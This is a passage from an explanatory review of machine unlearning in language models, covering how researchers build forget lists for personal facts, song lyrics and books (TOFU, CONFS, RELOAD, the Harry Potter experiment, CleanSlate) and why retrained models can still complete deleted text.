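When the request covered half of the learned facts, the omitted half ended at 0.624, barely below the 0.658 for authors whom nobody had asked the model to forget. Word overlap with the right answers was also similar, at 0.63 for the omitted facts and 0.64 for the other authors. For the requested facts it fell to 0.42, not far above Llama-2-7B's 0.36 before any training on TOFU. If a person listed only some of their details, the model would therefore largely forget those but retain the rest about as well as it retains other people's details.

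The experiment is a hard test of whether forgetting spreads, because the model learned each fact from a separate question and TOFU's facts have little to do with one another. A model that learned a person's job and home town from the same paragraph might connect them more closely. The unlearning method was plain gradient ascent, with no retain loss to protect other knowledge, which explains why facts about unrelated authors lost a third of their probability.

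### Asking a model to forget what it never knew

A cautious person might respond by listing everything about themselves, in case the model knows it. The last column of the table shows that this can damage answers the model should keep. Adding five facts per author that the model had never seen lowered the probability of the requested answers by only another 0.02, but lowered that of the retained answers from 0.658 to 0.412. On questions about real writers, which test more general knowledge, the probability of the right answer started at only 0.058. It ended at 0.063 with the partial request and 0.004 with the longer one, though word overlap differed much less (0.78 and 0.75, down from 0.89).

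Groups $A$ and $N$ are the same size, so the gradient for the longer request is the average of theirs, and the damage to the retain set splits into two parts:

$$\Delta L_R \;\approx\; \frac{\eta}{2}\,\langle g_A, g_R\rangle \;+\; \frac{\eta}{2}\,\langle g_N, g_R\rangle.$$

Kim and colleagues found that the part from the never-learned facts was much larger throughout. One reason is the loss itself. Before producing each token, the model computes a score for every candidate and converts the scores into probabilities. If the right token has probability $p$, gradient ascent pushes its score down with a force proportional to $1 - p$. For a memorised answer with $p = 0.995$, the initial force is 0.005. For an answer with $p = 0.1$ because it was not in the model's training data, the force is 0.9, or 180 times as strong.

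This push has no stored fact to remove. The model gives the unseen answer some probability only because it has learned English and how author biographies usually read, and it needs the same knowledge to answer questions about everyone else. Kim and colleagues found that the gradient for the never-learned facts overlapped broadly with the gradient for the retain set, while the gradient for the memorised facts hardly did. NPO doesn't protect against this at first, because its weight on each example starts at 1 whether or not the model had learned the answer.

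A developer can avoid much of this damage by asking the model each question in the request and dropping the ones the model can't answer. This improves the list's precision but not its recall, because nobody can test a fact that the request leaves out.

### Questioning the model to build the list

Kim and colleagues' remedy, CONFS, builds the list from the model's own answers. It needs only the person's name, not the training data or a list of details from the person. They count a fact as memorised if the model consistently states it when prompted. By this definition, a false statement also belongs on the list if the model keeps repeating it, which suits a person who wants a model to stop spreading an error about them. The definition doesn't identify which document the model learned the fact from. Kim and colleagues argue that nobody could identify it without the training data, because tests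 of whether a given text was in a language model's pretraining data do little better than chance.

The procedure begins with a prompt that names a person and asks the model to recall everything it can about them, including less common details. The researchers run this prompt five times, with some randomness in the sampling, because one answer rarely contains everything. GPT-4o then converts each claim into a triplet of subject, relation and object, such as (Donald Trump, education, Wharton School). It splits claims that contain several facts, such as a university and a degree, into several triplets.

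Next, the researchers ask the model follow-up questions. If the object of a triplet has attributes of its own, the model may have learned those too. For example, an author's book has a year of publication, so the researchers ask the model for the year. They add its answer to the list unless it replies that it doesn't know. GPT-4o then turns each triplet into a question with a single fact as its answer.

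The last step is a consistency check. The model answers every question five more times, and a smaller language model estimates the probability that each new answer contradicts the one on the list. A question-answer pair stays on the list if the average probability is below 0.7. This threshold is lenient because an answer that three of the five samples clearly contradict could still pass. Building the list took about four minutes per author on one high-end graphics processor.

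Kim and colleagues returned to TOFU to test how complete the lists were, because they knew all 400 facts the model had learned about its 20 authors. GPT-4o judged whether each fact appeared on a list. One comparison method, free recall, has a language model write question-and-answer pairs about the person from memory. The other follows the procedure of RWKU, an earlier benchmark in which the model also writes the text to be forgotten.

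| List | Pairs | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free recall | 392 | 17.7% | 9.4% |
| RWKU procedure | 4,000 | 15.8% | 25.8% |
| CONFS, before follow-up questions | 634 | 34.5% | 17.8% |
| CONFS, with follow-up questions | 757 | 37.5% | 22.7% |
| CONFS, after the consistency check | 300 | 37.8% | 43.0% |

The consistency check discarded more than half of the list and nearly doubled its precision. (The slight rise in recall must come from the judging, since removing entries can't add facts.) Even so, the best list contained well under half of what the model knew. The conditions were favourable, because the model had trained on these biographies so thoroughly that its answers to the original questions had an overlap of 0.98 with the correct ones. It could give nearly every fact when asked the right question, but it left out most of them when the researchers asked for everything.

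Kim and colleagues consider the recall figure conservative. TOFU's answers often combine several facts, and the judge gave no credit if CONFS had spread them over several questions. In more than half of the missed cases, at least one component was on the list. Counting those cases would raise recall to about 69% or more, but judging by the examples they give, that would be generous. For the answer that Behrouz Rohani is an author born in Tehran, the CONFS list has a question about where he resides, with the answer "Tehran". Removing his residence from a model could still leave his birthplace in it.

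The unlearning results suggest that the true coverage lies between these figures. After gradient ascent with the CONFS list, the average probability of all 400 answers was 0.37, and that of the retained answers was 0.62. If the list had missed 62% of the facts, and the model had forgotten those only as much as the retained ones, they alone would have contributed about 0.39 to the average, which is more than the actual 0.37. So either the list covered more than the strict count suggests or forgetting spread further than in the 15-fact experiment. Kim and colleagues' gradient measurements favour the first explanation, because $E_{\text{eg}}$ was again close to zero, although they calculated it on the model before unlearning.

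Gradient ascent did no better with the complete list of 400 pairs. It lowered the probability of the forgotten answers to 0.30 but also lowered that of the retained answers to 0.33, so the model lost both kinds of knowledge almost equally. When Kim and colleagues added a retain loss, the complete list did better than CONFS on both counts (0.45 against 0.52 for forgotten answers, and 0.84 against 0.78 for retained ones). A complete list seems to be of limited use when the unlearning method also affects knowledge that isn't on it.

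CONFS generally gave the best balance among the lists that need no training data. One of the invented authors, Hsiao Yun-Hwa, belongs to the LGBTQ+ community, the kind of fact a real person might especially want a model to forget. The model still stated this fact after unlearning with either free recall or the RWKU procedure, but after unlearning with CONFS it answered that her identity was unclear. Kim and colleagues also tested the method on CLEAR, a version of TOFU with artificial portraits, but several of those results vary so much between runs that the ranking is unreliable.

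### Famous people and private ones

RWKU tests unlearning on real public figures, chosen for the popularity of their Wikipedia pages. It supplies no documents to forget or retain, because outsiders don't have the pretraining corpus. Instead, the model writes about the person, and that text becomes the forget set. Kim and colleagues think such loose text makes it hard to isolate what the model has memorised. For Donald Trump, the RWKU procedure produced open-ended questions about his most significant achievement and his effect on political polarisation, while the CONFS questions were about how many children he has and his father's full name.

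The difference mattered less for real people than it had on TOFU. Kim and colleagues compared the two lists on ten of RWKU's targets. Before unlearning, the model's answers to direct questions about these people scored 0.521 for overlap with the right answers. Gradient ascent lowered the score to 0.065 with RWKU's own list and 0.060 with CONFS, and NPO lowered it to 0.080 with both. They report no repeated runs for this experiment, so such small gaps are weak evidence for either list. A clear difference appeared only when they trained the model to refuse. The score barely changed with RWKU's list, at 0.525, but fell to 0.368 with CONFS, and answers about related subjects also got somewhat worse. Nobody can calculate the recall of either list without knowing every fact the model holds about these ten people, and that full set is unknown.

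Neither benchmark resembles Emma Clark's case. TOFU's fictional authors have distinctive names, and the model trained on 20 clear statements about each. RWKU's targets are famous enough for a name to identify them. If a developer gave a model the name Emma Clark, it might describe a namesake or blend several women, and consistent answers wouldn't prove it had described the right one. Companies also train models not to reveal private information, as OpenAI told the Canadian regulators it had done. Such a model might decline to list anything, even if a cleverer prompt could still extract the details. Kim and colleagues limit their claims to facts that fit into triplets, and say that long narratives and knowledge about relationships and context may need another approach. For example, a model might have learned about somebody's divorce mainly as a story.

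### Deleting the data before unlearning

Every list of this kind requires the company to hold a file about the person it is trying to forget. Questioning the model makes this problem worse, because it collects scattered details in one place. Newatia, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* that companies often save up deletion requests and process them in batches, which can mean keeping data for months after a person asks for them to be erased. During that time, a thief could steal the data or an employee could misuse them. Newatia and colleagues say that the GDPR permits temporary retention for this purpose, but they think people deserve stronger protection.

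Their method, RELOAD, allows the company to delete the person's data at once. It relies on a gradient that the company saves at the end of training. If the total loss on the training data $D$ is the sum of the losses on the forget set $F$ and the retain set $R$, the gradients add up in the same way, so

$$\nabla L(F) = \nabla L(D) - \nabla L(R).$$

The company has saved $\nabla L(D)$ and can calculate $\nabla L(R)$ from the data it still holds. Subtracting the second from the first gives the gradient for the deleted data without using those data. This works only at the weights the model had when the company saved $\nabla L(D)$, so RELOAD takes a single step of gradient ascent.

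One step removes too little, so RELOAD then looks for the weights most closely fitted to the deleted data. For each weight, it divides the size of the forget gradient by the size of the full gradient. Newatia and colleagues reason that a low ratio marks a weight that already fits the deleted data well, because training has left little to correct there. RELOAD resets the weights with the lowest ratios to fresh starting values, then trains the model on the retain set until the model performs well again.

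Newatia and colleagues tested RELOAD mainly on image classifiers, which assign pictures to categories. When they removed a random tenth of the training images, the accuracy of RELOAD's model on those images differed from that of a retrained model by 0.3 percentage points, while the other methods shown differed by 13 to 74 points. They also tested two language models, Phi-1.5 and Llama-2-7B-Chat, on TOFU. When the task was to forget two authors, RELOAD reached a forget quality of 0.40 on the most lenient version of the test and slightly improved the model's general usefulness. With ten or twenty authors to forget, the model forgot them but lost much of its usefulness. Newatia and colleagues blame this loss on the small number of retained examples they were able to use, at most 195.

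Applying the method to a model's pretraining data would be much harder. The saved gradient has one entry per weight, so it is as large as the model, and calculating it exactly requires a pass through the entire corpus. If the company estimated the retain gradient from a sample, the error could easily be larger than the difference it was trying to measure, because one person's documents would contribute so little to the total. The saved gradient might also reveal something about the data used to compute it. Newatia and colleagues consider reconstructing that data impractical but don't claim to have proved it impossible.

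A company using RELOAD also has to find the person's data, because it must separate that data from everything else before deleting it. Newatia and colleagues repaired an image classifier after identifying only a tenth of the poisoned images in its training data, but poisoned images often share a pattern, while Emma Clark's job and her medical history may have nothing in common. If the search misses a page about her, the page's gradient appears in both $\nabla L(D)$ and $\nabla L(R)$ and cancels out in the subtraction, so the ascent step doesn't target it.

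## A song or a book copied across the web

A songwriter who wants a model to stop reciting her lyrics can give the developer the complete text, whereas Emma Clark couldn't supply a complete record of what a model knows about her. The developer then knows exactly which words the model shouldn't produce, but not where the model learned them, because fans, reviewers and programmers may have copied parts of the song onto pages the songwriter has never seen. An early experiment on this kind of request used a forget set that contained the Harry Potter novels but none of the copies on the web.

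### The attempt to forget Harry Potter

In *Who's Harry Potter?*, Eldan and Russinovich (2023) tried to make Llama-2-7B-Chat forget the novels. They had no access to the model's training data, so they built the forget set from the books (2.1 million tokens) and another million tokens of synthetic discussions, blog posts and encyclopedia-style entries about them.

They decided against gradient ascent because most words in a novel have nothing to do with its plot. If the text runs "Hello. My name is Harry", making "Harry" less likely mostly damages the model's grasp of "my name is". Instead, they gave the model a replacement for each token, namely the token that a model unfamiliar with the books might have predicted. GPT-4 listed about 1,500 names and expressions peculiar to the novels, with a generic substitute for each, such as "Jon" for "Harry" and "Skyball" for "Quidditch". Eldan and Russinovich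 made these substitutions in each passage, ran the original model on the result and recorded its score for every possible next token. They also trained a second copy of the model further on the forget set, which made it more likely to continue any text with Harry Potter material. With $v_{\text{sub}}$ for a token's score after the substitutions and $v_{\text{more}}$ for its score in the second copy, the target score is

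$$v_{\text{generic}} = v_{\text{sub}} - \alpha\,\max(0,\; v_{\text{more}} - v_{\text{sub}}), \qquad \alpha = 5.$$

A token that scores 8 after the substitutions and 9 in the second copy drops to 3, while a token whose score did not rise keeps the same score. Finally, they trained the original model to predict the highest-scoring token when it reads the unaltered passage.

This took about an hour on one graphics processor. The model's familiarity score, which GPT-4 assigned based on the model's answers to 300 prompts about the books, fell from 0.290 to 0.007. No score on the seven general benchmarks fell by more than 2.6 percentage points. A few details from the books still appeared in the model's answers. When Eldan and Russinovich asked for famous fictional schools, the answer included Hogwarts but attributed it to a "Harry Hex" series. They suspected that the forget set was too narrow,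 since it omitted subjects such as the merchandise and the theme park. That can't be the whole explanation, because the name "Hogwarts" appears throughout the novels and was one of the expressions GPT-4 had replaced.

Eldan and Russinovich published the model and invited others to find what remained of Harry Potter in it. Shostack (2024), in *The Boy Who Survived*, tried ten simple prompts, and two of the answers mentioned Harry Potter by name. One of these correctly explained that a "muggle" is a person without magic, but named Terry Pratchett as the author of the series. Shostack had chosen the word in case the forget set had missed it, and realised only afterwards that it was probably among the replaced terms.

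In *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*, Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024) confirmed that Eldan and Russinovich's unlearned model wrote much less Harry Potter material than the original. But it answered trivia questions about the novels about as well, and slightly better when the questions asked for short answers. They argue that the familiarity score suited Eldan and Russinovich's method, which trains a model to avoid the books' special vocabulary. They could also read the answers to easy questions from the model's internal activations as accurately as before unlearning. The model had also lost familiarity with related subjects, such as English mythology and the production of the Harry Potter films.

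*Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues, 2024) counts a text as memorised if some prompt with fewer tokens than the text, however meaningless, makes the model output it. On this test, a model that had undergone unlearning of Harry Potter still had nearly as much of the text memorised as before. The test seems to detect stored text rather than mere fluency, because the researchers never found such a prompt for news sentences published after the models they tested had been trained.

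These tests show that unlearning left a good deal of knowledge in the model, but they can't show whether a longer list would have removed it. The model may have learned the trivia from fan sites that the forget set didn't cover, or the method might have failed even with every relevant page on the list.

### Measuring whether a model can recite a work

*What to Forget in Unlearning?* (Jha, Allouah and colleagues, 2026) studies how to turn a request to forget a song or book into a list of passages. Its benchmark, CleanSlate, covers 4,616 songs from the American Billboard Hot 100 charts between 1970 and 2025 and 50 books, most of them from Project Gutenberg, a free online library. The goal is only for a model to stop reproducing the words of a work. The model should still know what the work is about and who wrote it, and be able to recite every other work.

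They cut each work into overlapping windows, starting a new one every 10 characters. A window consists of 100 characters of prefix, $x$, and the next 100 characters of suffix, $z$. The probability that a model given the prefix continues with exactly that suffix is

$$p_z = \prod_{t=1}^{|z|} p_\theta(z_t \mid x, z_{<t}),$$

where $z_t$ is the suffix's $t$-th token and $z_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before it. The window counts as extractable if $p_z$ is at least 0.001, which means that the model would produce the exact suffix about once in a thousand attempts.

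The threshold comes from Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*. They tested 14 models on 200 books and found that most of the models hadn't memorised most of the books. But Llama 3.1 70B reproduced nearly all of the first Harry Potter novel when given only its opening words. They used suffixes of 50 tokens, so a probability of 0.001 requires an average of about 87% per token. A 100-character window in CleanSlate is roughly 25 tokens of English, so it requires an average of only about 76%.

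The easier test can wrongly count passages as memorised. The Weeknd released "Drive" in 2025, after Llama-3.1-8B and Olmo-3-32B were trained, but both models assign high probability to parts of its chorus. In those windows the suffix is nearly the same as the prefix, so a model can complete them by repeating the prefix. A search of the training data would find no source for such a completion.

Jha and colleagues tested six models with 7 to 32 billion weights. For each model, they sampled 50 works to suppress from those with at least 5% of their windows extractable, except for Olmo-3-7B, for which only 38 works qualified. Most of the text in these works was not extractable even before unlearning. For Llama-3.1-8B, 599 of the 8,513 windows in the works to suppress were extractable, as were 11,130 of the roughly 4 million windows in all the other works.

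The benchmark has 12,088 short-answer questions to check that a model still knows what the works contain. One question is where the Dursleys make Harry Potter sleep (in the cupboard under the stairs). Six standard tests measure damage to general abilities, including mathematics, reasoning and programming.

### How far a song spreads

Before building any lists, Jha and colleagues measured each work's footprint in the corpus. They used the search tool from *Infini-gram mini* (2025), which stores a corpus as a compressed index of its raw bytes. The index lets a user count and locate any string without scanning the whole corpus.

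If a work has $m$ words, its coverage at length $N$ is the share of those words that lie inside some run of at least $N$ consecutive words found in the corpus:

$$\text{cov}_{\ge N} = \frac{1}{m}\,\bigl|\{\,j : \text{word } j \text{ lies in a matching run of at least } N \text{ words}\,\}\bigr|.$$

Suppose a verse has 40 words, and the corpus contains one run of 10 of them and a separate run of 6. The coverage is 40% (16/40) at $N = 5$ and 25% (10/40) at $N = 7$, because the run of 6 is then too short to count. Longer runs are better evidence of copying, since any large corpus contains many ordinary five-word phrases by coincidence.

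For Rick Astley's "Never Gonna Give You Up", coverage was 94.2% at five words and 56.4% at twenty-five. The matches came from at least 147 documents in a sample of the data used for midtraining, a late stage of training on a selected mix of text. Jha and colleagues found the lyrics in a Python file on GitHub, a newspaper report about a flash mob, a programming answer that used them as filler text, and a food review that worked the chorus into a description of a sandwich. A curator who searched only lyrics websites would miss all of these. In the same sample, 98.6% of the works in the benchmark had at least one five-word match, and the median number of documents retrieved per work was 119.

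These figures are not a count of copies, because exact matching misses translations, paraphrases, and text that differs by even a capital letter or an extra space. A five-word match may also be unrelated to the song.

Jha and colleagues call the spread of a work's text after its release "outward diffusion", and it can happen quickly. Morgan Wallen released "Smile" on 31 December 2024. A web crawl from January 2025 already contained the whole song in runs of at least 50 words, and some of those runs had more than 10,000 matches.

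Text can also enter a new work from older sources, which is called inward diffusion. The Weeknd's "Red Terror" came out after the midtraining data were collected, but about 20% of its text appears in those data in runs of at least seven words, because the song quotes a poem from 1910. Other new songs share idioms and stock phrases with old forum posts, reviews and religious texts. If the model can recite the quoted lines, it may have learned them from pages about the poem. Adding those pages to the forget set may damage the model's knowledge of the poem, which nobody asked it to forget, but the lines may remain extractable if the curator leaves the pages out.

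The passages a model could recite were often the ones with many matches in the corpus, such as choruses and famous quotations. Jha and colleagues don't treat this as proof that the model learned the words from the matching documents. A chorus also repeats within the song, which makes it easier to predict, and models can complete some passages even after researchers delete every exact match from the training data. Influence estimation, which tries to measure how much each training document contributed to an output, would address the question more directly, but nobody has yet made it practical for requests like these across trillions of tokens.

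### Three ways to build the list

Jha and colleagues compared three kinds of curator. The simplest uses BM25, a standard keyword search that ranks texts by the words they share with the query, giving rare words more weight. They split the corpus into segments of up to 2,000 characters and kept the 100 highest-ranked segments for each work. They ran this search on the midtraining sample and, separately, on about a ninth of a much larger pretraining corpus.

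Another curator uses Infini-gram to find exact matches in the midtraining sample. For each character of the work, it finds the longest string starting there that also occurs in the sample, then keeps the 100 longest strings. Matches that start one character apart count separately, so one complete copy of a song could supply all 100.

Both search curators cut the retrieved text into windows like those in the test and keep at most 128 windows per work. Each document can contribute four windows before any document contributes more, so 32 sufficiently long documents reach that limit. The forget set therefore contains only part of what the search found, and some of its windows may contain none of the song. For example, a 2,000-character segment from a food review might quote one line of lyrics, while the four windows taken from it at regular intervals contain only remarks about the food. The exact-match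 curator keeps its windows close to the matching string, but the forget loss applies only to the suffix, which may be the prose that follows a quotation.

The last curator, which Jha and colleagues call evaluation-aware, lists every window of the requested works, including the passages they later use to check whether the model has forgotten them. They use this curator to find out what unlearning can do when search is no longer an obstacle. It doesn't find the other documents that contain the same words, so its list is complete for the test but not for the corpus footprint.

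The table shows the results when Jha and colleagues gave each list to SimNPO, Fan and colleagues' variant of negative preference optimization. The figures are averages over the six models. The first two columns of numbers give the percentage reduction in extractable windows, and the last two give the change in accuracy in percentage points.

| List | Requested works | Other works | Questions about content | General abilities |
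|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25, pretraining sample | 21.4 | 23.4 | −1.1 | −0.5 |
| BM25, midtraining sample | 20.5 | 26.1 | −1.5 | −1.0 |
| Infini-gram, midtraining sample | 21.6 | 26.2 | −1.2 | −0.4 |
| All test passages | 99.4 | 86.3 | −6.5 | −5.5 |

With the search lists, the models lost on average about a fifth of the extractable windows they were supposed to lose and slightly more of those they were supposed to keep. With the test passages, they lost nearly all of the requested windows but also most of the others. Results varied widely between models. The midtraining BM25 list removed 46% of the requested windows from Gemma-3-12B but less than 3% from Olmo-3-7B and Qwen3-8B. Only Olmo-3-32B lost clearly more from the requested works (43 to 45%) than from the others (31 to 36%) with the search lists. Gemma-3-12B also lost more from the requested works with each search list, but by less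 than three percentage points.

### One list, three methods

The results changed a great deal when Jha and colleagues gave the same lists to other unlearning methods. They tested SimNPO, RMU and UNDIAL on Llama-3.1-8B, Olmo-3-7B and Qwen3-8B. Each cell below gives the average percentage reduction for the requested works, then for the other works.

| List | SimNPO | RMU | UNDIAL |
|---|---|---|---|
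| BM25, pretraining sample | 10.5 / 18.7 | 32.8 / 35.5 | 98.2 / 83.5 |
| BM25, midtraining sample | 6.8 / 20.1 | 37.4 / 48.2 | 92.9 / 86.5 |
| Infini-gram, midtraining sample | 7.9 / 20.6 | 34.8 / 44.3 | 84.5 / 79.0 |
| All test passages | 100.0 / 84.9 | 67.5 / 66.1 | 100.0 / 84.1 |

With the BM25 list from the pretraining sample, SimNPO removed about a tenth of the requested windows. UNDIAL removed nearly all of them, but it also removed 83.5% of the windows in other works. RMU removed 32.8% on average, but Llama-3.1-8B lost 97% of the requested windows while the other two models hardly changed. Llama had stopped working, with its accuracy falling from about 51% to 2% on the mathematics test and from 65% to roughly zero on the reasoning test.

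### Whether the list or the method is at fault

The SimNPO results suggest that the search lists were too incomplete. For Llama-3.1-8B, SimNPO removed 16.7% of the requested extractable windows with the midtraining BM25 list (6,350 windows) and all of them with the list of test passages (8,513 windows). The lists are close enough in size that their contents probably explain most of the difference. That reasoning is weaker for Olmo-3-32B, where the list of test passages had 67,323 windows and the BM25 list had 6,381. Jha and colleagues kept the number of passes through the list fixed, so the larger list also gave the model more than ten times as many updates.

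But UNDIAL removed nearly all of the requested windows with the same incomplete lists, so it could suppress the lyrics without whatever the searches had missed. The low figures for SimNPO may partly reflect how lightly Jha and colleagues applied it. They gave its forget loss an eighth of the weight they used for the other two methods, and trained for one pass through the list instead of two. The comparison therefore can't show that UNDIAL is the better method, or that SimNPO would fail with the search lists under stronger settings.

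They also didn't measure the recall of the search lists. Doing so would require knowing which documents each model learned the words from. They searched the same two corpora for all six models, though only the two Olmo models come from the project that compiled that data. That connection made no consistent difference, since one Olmo model responded strongly to the search lists and the other hardly at all.

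Other experiments confirm that a method can fail even when nothing is missing from the list. *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need For Unlearning* (2026) tests methods on MUSE's Harry Potter task, where the researchers supply the full text they added to the model. Versions of NPO and SimNPO still removed only part of the model's knowledge of the novels, and versions of gradient ascent destroyed its knowledge of the texts it was meant to keep. If a model can still recite a song after unlearning, that alone doesn't prove the curator overlooked a copy.

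The evidence that these methods also remove text they weren't asked to remove is stronger. Every passage on the evaluation-aware list came from a requested work, but after unlearning with SimNPO, the models lost an average of 86.3% of the extractable windows in other works. Llama-3.1-8B lost essentially all 11,130 of them. Jha and colleagues point out that some songs share phrases, but 50 works can't plausibly share text with every memorised passage in thousands of others.

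The experiment's setup may explain much of this loss. The retain set consisted of 1,646 Wikipedia passages and contained no songs or books. The forget loss lowered the probability of lyrics, and nothing in the training penalized losing the lyrics of other songs. A model that became less likely to continue any lyrics would therefore satisfy both parts of the objective. Putting other songs in the retain set would test this explanation, but Jha and colleagues did not do so. *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* (2026) reports that in a different experiment, on copyright in two languages, NPO eliminated exact matches with the works to be forgotten and left substantial overlap with those to be kept. The models in that experiment had learned the texts through fine-tuning, which may make selective forgetting easier.

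The threshold also makes the loss look larger than the change in the model. Suppose a model gives a 25-token suffix a probability of 0.01. If unlearning lowers each token's probability by a tenth, the suffix's probability falls to $0.01 \times 0.9^{25} \approx 0.0007$, and the window no longer counts as extractable. A small, general fall in token probabilities can therefore look like almost complete forgetting, for the requested works as well as the others. This may be why UNDIAL removed 84.1% of the extractable windows in other works with the test passages but left average performance on the general tests unchanged.

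A more precise list did preserve the model's general abilities better. With UNDIAL, they fell by an average of 1.3 to 5.3 percentage points with the search lists but rose by 0.1 points with the test passages. With RMU, they fell by 12.7 to 20.5 points with the search lists and by 5.9 with the test passages. Unlearning the prose around a quotation may do more harm than unlearning the lyrics themselves.

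CleanSlate therefore only partly supports each explanation. The search lists left out much of each work's footprint, but the experiment can't show how much of the weak forgetting was due to those gaps. It shows more convincingly that a list containing every passage in the test doesn't make forgetting selective, at least with these settings and a retain set made up entirely of Wikipedia text. Jha and colleagues doubled the request to 100 works on two models and found the same result.

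### Forgetting the words or the work

Even complete success on CleanSlate would show only that a model no longer continues particular prefixes with the exact words. The model may still produce the text when prompted differently. Schwarzschild and colleagues tested this by applying gradient ascent to a model trained on TOFU. After 16 steps, the model couldn't reproduce any of the forgotten answers exactly when asked the original questions, but specially optimised prompts, shorter than the answers, still made it produce a considerable share of them.

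For some rights holders, suppressing the words may be enough. CleanSlate's goal is a model that can no longer recite a song but can still answer questions about it. But *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* explains that European copyright law can also protect characters, plots and fictional worlds, and counting matching words does little to show whether a model still imitates those. A forget set for a claim over these elements would have to include summaries, fan fiction and reviews that share no sentence with the book.

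Cooper and colleagues argue that under American law a model that has memorised a substantial part of a work may itself contain an infringing copy, even if nobody has a practical way to extract it. A court that accepted this argument would need to know whether the text was still in the weights. A developer couldn't prove it was gone by showing that the probability of each passage had fallen below one in a thousand.

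## Retraining after every matching passage is deleted

If a model still recites a song after unlearning, as many did in Jha and colleagues' tests, either the search for copies missed something or the unlearning method failed. Retraining from scratch rules out a failed unlearning method, because a new model can't have kept anything from documents it never trained on. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025), Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues found passages that a model could complete, deleted every match from its corpus and trained a new model from scratch, which could still complete some of the passages.

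### What counts as a match

Their rule for deciding whether a corpus contains a text is n-gram membership. A text $x$ is a member of a corpus $D$ if it shares at least one run of $n$ consecutive tokens with some document in $D$:

$$\text{n-grams}(x) \cap \text{n-grams}(d) \neq \emptyset \quad \text{for some } d \in D.$$

For a passage of 50 tokens, the strictest definition of a match is $n = 50$, which requires the whole passage to occur exactly. A copy with one extra comma doesn't count. With $n = 5$, any shared run of five tokens is enough, so a sentence from the United States Constitution would match many unrelated legal texts that contain "shall enjoy the right to". Developers use similar rules to check whether test questions have leaked into their training data. OpenAI looked for shared strings of 50 characters for GPT-4, and Meta looked for shared runs of eight tokens for Llama 3.

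Liu and colleagues trained models with the GPT-2 architecture and up to 2.8 billion weights on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web pages. They gave each model the first 25 tokens of every document in the corpus and checked whether the model, always choosing the most probable next token, reproduced the following 25 exactly. The model with 1.6 billion weights completed 151,598 of these 50-token passages.

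They then moved a 50-token window along the corpus and deleted the window's contents whenever they shared an $n$-gram with any of those passages. They trained a new model from scratch on the remaining text. The table shows the results for the 1.6-billion-weight model at four values of $n$.

| $n$ | Share of the corpus kept | Passages still completed |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 99.95% | 40.1% |
| 20 | 99.4% | 8.0% |
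| 10 | 98.4% | 2.6% |
| 5 | 69% | 1.1% |

A model retrained after every exact copy was deleted still completed about 60,700 of the passages. Results for the largest model were almost the same, at 40.7% with $n = 50$ and 1.0% with $n = 5$.

The broadest rule nearly stopped the completions but deleted almost a third of the corpus, roughly 10 billion tokens, although the passages themselves total only 7.6 million. A smaller $n$ increases recall of the text that supports a completion, but most of the text it adds to the list may be unrelated to the passage.

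The 40% figure probably wouldn't apply to a novel or a news article. All the passages come from the openings of web pages, where standard wording is common. Many of those the model could still reproduce after retraining were templates for study guides, slide presentations or family-history sites.

### Why the new model could still complete them

One reason a model can still complete a deleted passage is that near-copies remain in its training data. The retrained model could complete the Sixth Amendment to the Constitution, on the right to a fair trial, after Liu and colleagues had removed every exact copy of that 50-token passage. The corpus still contained two versions that a reader would call copies but that do not match at $n = 50$. One left out the words "speedy and public", and the other printed "state" without a capital letter.

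Templates have a similar effect. A site that sells essays repeats the same offer on every page and changes only the essay's title, so a model that has read a hundred of these pages can complete one it has never seen. Liu and colleagues randomly chose six surviving passages, two for each of the three larger values of $n$, searched the corpus for text that differed by fewer than 20 tokens, and found near-copies of all six. The search took too much computation to repeat for thousands of passages, so nobody knows how many of the others had near-copies.

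Other passages follow a regular pattern. With $n = 5$, the survivors included the ten times table, the alphabet, and a list of US state postal abbreviations. As the deletion rule became broader, the original GPT-2, which OpenAI had trained on different data, completed a larger share of the survivors. This suggests that more of them were text any competent model could continue.

One survivor at $n = 5$ lists the first presidents of the United States with their terms of office. The model can't complete that list by counting alone, because it has to know that Jefferson followed Adams and served from 1801 to 1809. It presumably learned this from texts that give the same facts in other words or with different punctuation. Liu and colleagues report no completions that did more than reconstruct similar text or continue a recognisable pattern. Their models were small, however, and a larger one might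 piece together more.

### Teaching a text without showing it

In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues tried to make models learn a text from training data that contained no match for it. They chose recent texts of about 1,000 characters, including part of a newspaper article and a company's blog post. For each text, they produced up to 2,000 altered versions, changed often enough that none shared an n-gram with the original. They then fine-tuned existing models with 0.5 to 9 billion weights on the altered versions.

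Many of the models could then complete the original text, sometimes after only a few training steps. Some kinds of alteration worked much better than others, and larger models generally succeeded more often. The altered versions lack different parts of the original, so the model can learn the whole text from the set.

Someone could therefore deliberately hide a text from a search for matches. It's less clear how often this happens by accident. Liu and colleagues compare their alterations to real excerpts and to transcripts with misspelt words or missing capitals, but few texts exist online in hundreds of independently damaged versions. They also say they failed to produce the effect with natural data.

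### Whether there is anything left to unlearn

Each retrained model in the first experiment is an example of exact unlearning. The forget set was everything the rule matched, and training from scratch removed its influence completely. With $n = 50$, the model still reproduced two passages in five because the rule had left near-copies of them in the corpus. Exact unlearning can therefore be only as good as the rule used to choose what to delete, just as retraining doesn't help against poisoned data that nobody has detected.

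By the formal definition of unlearning, a model that can complete a text without having trained on it has nothing to unlearn. The definition uses the retrained model as the standard, so anything that model can still do did not depend on the forget set. Georgiev, Park and colleagues give an example from Harry Potter in a summary of their unlearning research: "He made several important telephone calls and shouted a bit more." Many books contain sentences like this, so a model that has never trained on the novels may well be able to complete it.

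The objection is convincing for the ten times table. For the Sixth Amendment, it depends on what "without having trained on it" means, since the model had read slightly different versions of the amendment. Reducing $n$ from 50 to 20 deleted only another 0.6% of the corpus, too little to weaken the model generally, but the share of passages it could complete fell from 40% to 8%. About four-fifths of the completions that survived the exact rule therefore seem to have been like the Sixth Amendment, in that they depended on a small amount of closely matching text. In those cases, a curator still had text to delete and had only set the cutoff wrongly.

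The objection also matters less to someone who wants to suppress an output. A songwriter whose lyrics a model recites gains nothing from learning that the model picked them up from misquotations. Liu and colleagues similarly warn that unlearning alone may not prevent a model from generating a particular text.

### From matching text to influence

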